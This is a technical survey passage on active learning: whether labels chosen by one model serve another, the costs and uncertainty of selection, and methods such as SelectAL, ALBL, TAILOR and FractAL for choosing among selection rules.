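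Actively chosen labels can mislead even when the new model differs from the old one only in its settings. Pardakhti and colleagues used an SVM with default settings to choose up to 55 examples, then ran cross-validation on those examples to look for better settings. This worked well on datasets that were hard to classify. On easier ones, cross-validation underestimated the original SVM's performance because the examples were the hardest ones for that particular SVM. A team that compares possible successors on actively chosen labels may therefore replace a good model needlessly.

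### A small model choosing for a larger one

Using a small model to choose which examples to label, then training a large model on them, would save computing time, especially when the pool of unlabeled examples is large. Tsvigun, Shelmanov and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* with pretrained language models, on two text-classification and two entity-recognition datasets. When DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT trained to imitate its predictions, chose the examples, BERT did about as well as when it chose its own.

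When DistilBERT selected the training examples for ELECTRA, a model from another family, ELECTRA did clearly worse than with examples it selected itself. Full-sized BERT and ELECTRA also selected poorly for each other, so size wasn't the reason. The loss appeared in entity recognition too. This is compatible with the earlier success on that task, because Tsvigun and colleagues measured the loss against the successor's own selections, while the earlier comparison was with random labels.

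To see why copies work, the researchers trained several models on 1% of a news collection and compared their uncertainty about the rest. Each model usually agreed most with its own copy or with the model it was copied from. Models with similar uncertainty choose similar examples to label, so comparing uncertainty may be a better test of compatibility than comparing size or general design. A team could run this test using a seed set before paying for more labels.

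They also found a way to train a successor from another family:

1. DistilBERT chooses the examples that people label.
2. BERT trains on those labels and predicts labels for the rest of the pool.
3. A filter removes the predicted labels that are most likely to be wrong.
4. The successor trains on the human labels and the remaining predicted ones.

ELECTRA then did about as well as when it chose its own labels, or slightly better. On the news collection, using DistilBERT also cut the total time for choosing examples and training by about 35%. But the predicted labels give the successor far more training data, which could help it no matter how the examples for people to label were chosen. A fair test of the selection would also add predicted labels to the random-sampling runs. Tsvigun and colleagues also warn that the method can make the successor worse if the model that predicts the labels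 is much weaker.

DistilBERT uses only 40% less memory than BERT, so the result is weak evidence about models that differ much more in size. In the chatbot preference data from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, only about half as many examples were difficult for the largest model as for the smallest. If the smallest model chose at random from the examples that were difficult for it, roughly half the labels would go to examples that were easy for the largest model.

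Some transfers between different networks work. In Munjal and colleagues' test, for example, ResNet-18 was trained successfully on photographs selected using VGG16. *Active Learning for Multiple Target Models* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2026) considers teams that must train models of different sizes for different devices. It shows theoretically that active learning can need fewer labels than random sampling even when all the models share one labelled set. This requires knowing the target models before labelling starts, which is impossible for a model that nobody has built yet.

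## What it costs not to know in advance

The most direct way to find out whether active learning will help a project is to label one set of examples chosen by a rule and another chosen at random, train a model on each, and compare the models on a third labelled set. But this would probably take more labels than active learning could save. Josh Attenberg and Foster Provost raised this objection in 2011. As Ghose and Nguyen restate it, a team that had enough labels to compare rules wouldn't need active learning. The same problem affects the choice of batch size, seed set and any settings the rule has. Ghose and Nguyen note that no established test on unlabelled data can settle these choices.

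### One attempt per project

Researchers who simulate annotation can repeat the process as often as they like and average the results, but a real project gets only one run. Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, point out that a team can retrain a bad model but can't recover a labelling budget it has spent. By their count, even a modest simulation trains 1,250 models, one for each combination of five acquisition functions, ten rounds, five random seeds and five datasets.

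Experiments on fully labelled datasets also leave out some of the difficulty. Researchers know the class proportions and often use them to draw a well-balanced seed set. The data usually come from a fixed period, while a real pool may change during labelling. A model sometimes fails to train on a small labelled set, which makes its uncertainty scores meaningless. There is no agreed way to handle this.

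Other features of finished datasets may make active learning look worse than it is. Their creators often drop examples that annotators disagree on, which leaves a more uniform pool where one sample is about as good as another. In a real project, staff could discard the junk that a rule selects, but a simulation keeps it. Margatina and Aletras hypothesize that simulations underestimate active learning overall. A team therefore can't tell whether to adjust a published gain up or down.

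Live tests of active learning are rare. *The Practical Challenges of Active Learning* (Rostamizadeh and Kagy, 2019) describes using it in production to select documents for a model that segments Thai text. Annotators labelled a random sample and an actively chosen one at the same time, and several assumptions behind simulated evaluation largely did not hold.

A small trial may not settle the matter either. Hacohen and Weinshall compared random sampling with BADGE and with ProbCover, a rule for small budgets that tries to cover as much of the pool as possible with each label. These are their average accuracies over ten networks:

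| Dataset | Labels | Random sampling | ProbCover | BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 31.8 | 35.1 | 31.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 87.2 | 87.1 | 88.1 |
| ImageNet-50 (50 classes) | 200 | 9.3 | 11.4 | 9.4 |
| ImageNet-50 (50 classes) | 30,000 | 79.8 | 77.7 | 80.8 |

On ImageNet-50, ProbCover led random sampling by 2.1 points with 200 labels and trailed it by 2.1 points with 30,000. A team that planned to label 30,000 images and chose its method from a 200-label trial would have picked ProbCover, the worst of the three methods at 30,000 labels.

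### How many test labels a one-point difference needs

Suppose a team has trained one classifier on actively chosen labels and one on random labels, and wants to know which is more accurate. It tests both on the same random examples. Let $s$ be the share of examples on which exactly one classifier is right, and $d$ the difference in accuracy. Each example counts +1 if only the first classifier is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. These values have a mean of $d$ and a variance of $s - d^2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the team needs about

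$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{s - d^2}{d^2}$$

test labels. If the classifiers differ in correctness on 10% of examples and in accuracy by one point, then one is right alone on 5.5% and the other on 4.5%. The formula gives

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{0.10 - 0.0001}{0.0001} \approx 7{,}800$$

In Lowell and colleagues' experiments, the Movie Reviews pool held about 8,530 reviews, so 10% of it was about 850 labels. The test would need nine times as many. Together with the labels for training just one of the classifiers, it would use more reviews than the pool contains.

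With 850 test labels, the team could reliably detect only differences of about three points or more. Few of the gains in text classification are that large. If the classifiers differed in correctness on only 4% of examples, about 3,100 labels would be enough to detect a one-point difference, but the team can't know that percentage before testing.

Even a clear result would apply only to these two trained classifiers. A different seed set could reverse it, so comparing the selection rules themselves would require repeated runs, each with new training labels.

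### When the savings cover the costs

Active learning can reduce the number of labels needed without making a project cheaper. Even a simple uncertainty rule requires running the model over the whole pool in every round, and Ghose and Nguyen note that the cost depends on the model, the size of the pool and how long the team can wait. Retraining a deep network can take hours or days, according to Huseljic and colleagues. In the preference-training experiments of Oh and colleagues, active selection made each cycle 20.2 times as long.

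Annotators may have nothing to do while the model retrains. Larger batches mean fewer pauses but tend to make selection rules such as margin sampling less effective. The examples that active learning selects may also take longer to label.

A simple formula can bring these costs together. Suppose random sampling needs $n_R$ labels to reach a target accuracy and active learning needs $n_A$. Active learning saves money when

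$$c\,\big(n_R - (1+h)\,n_A\big) > F + Kr$$

where

- $c$ is the price of a label for a random example
- $h$ is the extra cost of an actively chosen label, as a fraction of $c$
- $F$ is the cost of setting up the system
- $K$ is the number of rounds
- $r$ is the cost of computing and waiting in each round.

Suppose a project needs 2,000 labels with random sampling and 1,200 with active learning. Active learning costs \$2,000 to set up and \$200 for each of ten rounds, for a total overhead of \$4,000. It saves 800 labels, so if all labels take equal effort, it breaks even at \$5 per label. With a medical specialist who charges \$20 per label, it saves \$16,000 on labels and \$12,000 overall. With crowd workers who charge \$0.10 per label, it saves \$80 on labels and loses \$3,920 overall.

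If the chosen examples take 25% longer to label, the break-even price rises to \$8. If they take two-thirds longer, 1,200 active labels cost as much as 2,000 random ones, so active learning loses money at any price.

These figures apply only if the team knows how many labels it will save. Suppose it has a 60% chance of saving 800 labels and a 40% chance of needing 800 extra. The 60% is close to the share of comparisons that active learning won in Lowell and colleagues' text-classification tests, but the gain and loss are set equal only for illustration. The expected saving falls to 160 labels, and the break-even price rises from \$5 to \$25 per label. At \$20 per label, active learning would lose the team \$800 on average, so it should choose random sampling.

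If the team could tell in advance which projects would benefit, it would use active learning only for those. It would save \$12,000 on 60% of its projects, so not knowing costs an average of \$7,200 per project in this example, compared with \$40,000 for labelling the random sample. Buying 7,800 test labels to find out would cost \$156,000.

The formula also leaves out any loss when the team later trains a different model on the same labels. That loss is hard to estimate because nobody knows which model the team will train next.

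### Testing what the model can do without

Hacohen and Weinshall's method, SelectAL, tries to avoid the cost of test labels by experimenting on labels the team already has. If a model suffers most from losing a certain kind of example, it may also gain most from getting more of them. Before each round, SelectAL follows these steps:

1. It picks three groups of labelled examples, each about 5% of the labelled set. One group is typical, one is atypical and one is random. Every class contributes equally, with at least one example each.
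2. It removes one group at a time and trains a model on what remains.
3. It estimates each model's accuracy by cross-validation, repeatedly holding out 1% of the labelled data.
4. It finds the group whose removal hurt most. If that is the typical group, the next batch comes from a rule for small budgets, such as ProbCover. If it is the atypical group, the batch comes from a rule for large budgets, such as BADGE. Otherwise, the batch is random.

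On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-50, SelectAL matched the better of ProbCover and BADGE both with 200 labels and with 30,000 or more. As the budget grew, it always switched from the small-budget rule to random sampling and then to the large-budget rule. The theory of easy and hard regions predicts this order but can't give the switching point, which the test estimates.

The test works only if the removed groups are chosen without using their labels. When Hacohen and Weinshall used BADGE to choose which examples to remove, the model did better than after random removal at every budget. They suggest that examples lose some of their value once the model has trained on them. SelectAL can therefore estimate whether a budget counts as small or large, but it can't directly compare two rules that use labels, such as BADGE and margin sampling.

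Its signal is also weak when labels are scarce. With 100 labels for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, removing one example per class takes away most of the labelled set, and holding out 1% leaves one test image at a time. In later rounds, the held-out images come from a set that earlier rules selected, so they may not represent the pool.

### Rewarding the rules that seem to work

Other methods treat the choice of rule as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between trying them all and playing the one that has paid best so far. *Active Learning by Learning* (Hsu and Lin, 2015) introduced ALBL, which treats each selection rule as a machine. ALBL keeps a weight for each rule, uses the weights to draw a rule at random, and updates them according to a reward after each selection. No rule's probability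 of being drawn can fall below a set minimum.

The ideal reward would be accuracy on a test set, but the team doesn't have one. ALBL estimates it from the selected examples, using the kind of weighting that corrects statistical bias. After $t$ selections from a collection of $n$ examples, the reward for classifier $f$ is

$$\frac{1}{nt}\sum_{j=1}^{t} \frac{\mathbf{1}[f(x_j) = y_j]}{q_j}$$

where $q_j$ is the probability with which ALBL selected example $x_j$, and $y_j$ is its label. Random sampling is always one of the rules, which keeps every $q_j$ above zero.

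Hsu and Lin tested ALBL with an SVM on six small datasets, starting with one label per class. It chose among random sampling, uncertainty sampling and two rules that also consider how representative an example is. They ranked the four rules by accuracy for each dataset at seven budgets, then compared ALBL with each rule over ten runs:

| ALBL compared with | Significant wins | Ties | Significant losses |
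|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule | 3 | 37 | 2 |
| Second-best rule | 6 | 35 | 1 |
| Third-best rule | 10 | 32 | 0 |
| Worst rule | 25 | 17 | 0 |

ALBL seldom did significantly worse than the best rule, which a team couldn't have identified in advance. But with only ten runs on small datasets, modest differences would go undetected, and ALBL tied with the worst rule in 17 of 42 comparisons. It did about as well as, or better than, the best fixed mixture of two rules. That mixture differed between datasets and changed as labels accumulated, so a team would have struggled to choose it beforehand.

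The reward is an unbiased estimate of accuracy only if the classifier didn't learn from the selected examples, and ALBL's classifier did. This matters most for deep networks, which get almost every training example right, as Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2023) note in *Algorithm Selection for Deep Active Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*. The reward then depends only on the selection probabilities, so it can't be used to tell which rule helped. In their experiments on ten image datasets, ALBL did about as well as choosing a rule at random each time.

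Zhang and colleagues' own method, TAILOR, uses the balance of classes as its signal. With $K$ classes, a label from class $i$ earns a reward of

$$\frac{1}{K \max(1, \text{count}_i)}$$

where $\text{count}_i$ is the number of labels already collected for that class. If one class has 5 labels and another has 100, a new example of the smaller class earns 20 times as much.

For each rule, TAILOR keeps a range of plausible estimates of the class mix that the rule tends to find. It fills a batch one example at a time, drawing an estimate for every rule and using the rule with the highest expected reward. This method, called Thompson sampling, allows rules with uncertain estimates to be tried. A batch of 500 labels provides 500 observations about the rules, so TAILOR can learn in 10 or 20 rounds without a validation set.

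It matched or beat the accuracy of the best candidate rule on nine of the ten datasets. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, it beat every candidate by combining several of them. But all ten datasets had classes of uneven size, and on six of them Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy with an average that gives each class equal weight, which suits a method designed to balance the classes.

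A more balanced training set isn't always more useful. On the tenth dataset, Caltech256, TAILOR collected a more balanced set than least-confidence sampling but produced a less accurate model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the larger classes still needed more examples. TAILOR also gives the same reward for a useful picture of a rare animal as for a near-copy of one already labelled. On a balanced dataset, most rules find similar class mixes, so the reward may not help choose between them. Zhang and colleagues left that case to future work.

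### Dividing each batch among several rules

Gupta and Lopez (2026), in *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning*, designed a method called FractAL for projects with only a few large batches, such as biology experiments that take weeks per round. It gives every rule a share of each batch. After training, it estimates how much the loss on a validation set would fall if each rule's latest examples had slightly more weight. It then updates the rules' shares, with $p_k$ for the old share of rule $k$ and $\bar{r}_k$ for its reward, averaged over recent rounds:

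$$p_k^{\text{new}} \propto p_k \exp\!\Big(\frac{3\,\bar{r}_k}{\max_j |\bar{r}_j|}\Big)$$

A small minimum share keeps every rule in use. If four rules start with 25% each, and one earns a positive reward while the others earn zero, that rule's share rises to about 87%.

Gupta and Lopez compared FractAL with earlier methods on seven tasks. They gave ALBL a validation set for its reward and extended SelectAL to choose among more rules. They also tested *AutoAL* (2024), which learns to select by treating half of the labelled set as labelled and the other half as the pool. Equal split divides each batch evenly.

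| Task | Random | Equal split | ALBL | SelectAL | *AutoAL* | FractAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, three rules | 69.4 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 67.5 | 70.2 |
| CIFAR-10, eight rules | 69.4 | 69.1 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 68.3 | 69.8 |
| Metabolic network (error) | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Robot movement (error) | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Diamond prices (error) | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
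| Gene effects, myeloid cells | 0.417 | 0.428 | 0.429 | 0.435 | 0.434 | 0.436 |
| Gene effects, T cells | 0.340 | 0.344 | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.360 | 0.364 |

Higher numbers are better except in the rows marked "error". FractAL was the only method that beat random sampling on every task. The others all lost to random sampling at least once on CIFAR-10, where core-set selection was the weakest rule and used part of their budgets. But core-set selection was the strongest rule on the gene tasks, so a team couldn't safely have excluded it in advance.

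FractAL's reward depends on extra labels, however. On CIFAR-10, it used a validation set of 1,024 labeled images in addition to about 5,000 training labels. Random sampling doesn't need a validation set to choose examples, so a team could train on those labels instead. Hacohen and Weinshall measured 76.0% accuracy for random sampling with 8,000 labels, using the training procedure that Gupta and Lopez followed. If accuracy rises steadily to that level from 69.4% at 5,000 labels, another 1,024 random labels would add about two points, more than FractAL's lead of 0.8.

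This estimate combines two studies and is approximate. The objection also doesn't apply if a team needs a validation set anyway, for example to tune its model. The gains on the metabolic network were much larger, and even an equal split achieved most of them.

Choosing a rule can also take time. Over a full run on CIFAR-10 with eight rules, choosing which to use took half a minute with FractAL, 19.8 minutes with SelectAL and 28.5 minutes with *AutoAL*. Hacohen and Weinshall had called SelectAL's extra time negligible, but their version compares only three groups.

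### Mixing in random labels

A simpler hedge is to reserve part of the budget for random labels. If half the labels are random, the team needs at most twice as many labels as with random sampling alone, even if the other half turn out to be useless. If only a tenth are random, it could need ten times as many.

This limit assumes that the actively chosen labels do no harm. In Dasgupta's example with four groups on a line, they can outvote the random ones and keep the classifier at the wrong threshold. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, address this by weighting the labels to correct for non-random selection. A set of slides titled *active learning* describes how to choose each example's labelling probability when examples arrive one at a time:

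1. Find the classifier with the lowest weighted error so far.
2. Find the best classifier that would give the new example a different label.
3. If their errors are close, request the label for certain. Otherwise, request it with a probability that shrinks as the gap and the number of examples seen grow.

With this weighting, the classifier approaches the best one available as data accumulate, whatever probabilities the team uses, as long as they are above zero. This doesn't guarantee an advantage at a small budget, and it doesn't address the overfitting that made weighting unhelpful for neural networks. Țifrea and colleagues also found that adding random labels didn't remove margin sampling's losses in their experiments.

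Labeling randomly chosen examples also sacrifices some accuracy when active learning is working. In Hacohen and Weinshall's theory, mixing random and active choices is best only near the budget where the preferred kind of example changes. Far from that point, every new label should come from the better rule. On CIFAR-10 with 8,000 labels, near the switch, most active rules were within half a point of random sampling, so mixing in random choices would have barely reduced accuracy.

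The random labels can instead serve as a validation set. With 200 of them, a team couldn't reliably compare good rules, but it would notice a model that had collapsed. The labels also have a 95% chance of including at least one example from any given group that makes up 1.5% of the pool, so they are a useful check for groups that selection has missed.

Reserving 200 labels is reasonable when the budget is in the thousands, the pool may contain unknown groups, or the team expects to change models. With a budget of 100, reserving 20% would set aside only 20 labels, too few for either purpose.

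### Choosing a default

A team that doesn't want to build a system for choosing rules could use margin sampling. It lost least often of the four rules in Ghose and Nguyen's study, but still too often to use without checking. Benchmark results differ on whether it is the safest rule, and Huseljic and colleagues cite two benchmarks that favoured BADGE. In Hacohen and Weinshall's results for CIFAR-10 with 8,000 labels, margin sampling scored nearly five points below random sampling. The closely related entropy and least-confidence rules scored slightly above random sampling, so the margin figure may be a misprint.

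Margin sampling makes the most sense when labels are expensive, the model already predicts fairly well and can reach a low error, and the same model is used to select the examples and is then trained on them. It is also more useful with small batches and rare classes. For a first batch of a few dozen images, picking typical examples works better if good pretrained features are available.

Random sampling is the better default when labels are cheap, when retraining would keep annotators waiting, or when several future models will share the labels. It also suits a project that must report its model's accuracy but can't afford a separate test set, because cross-validation on randomly sampled examples gives a fair estimate.
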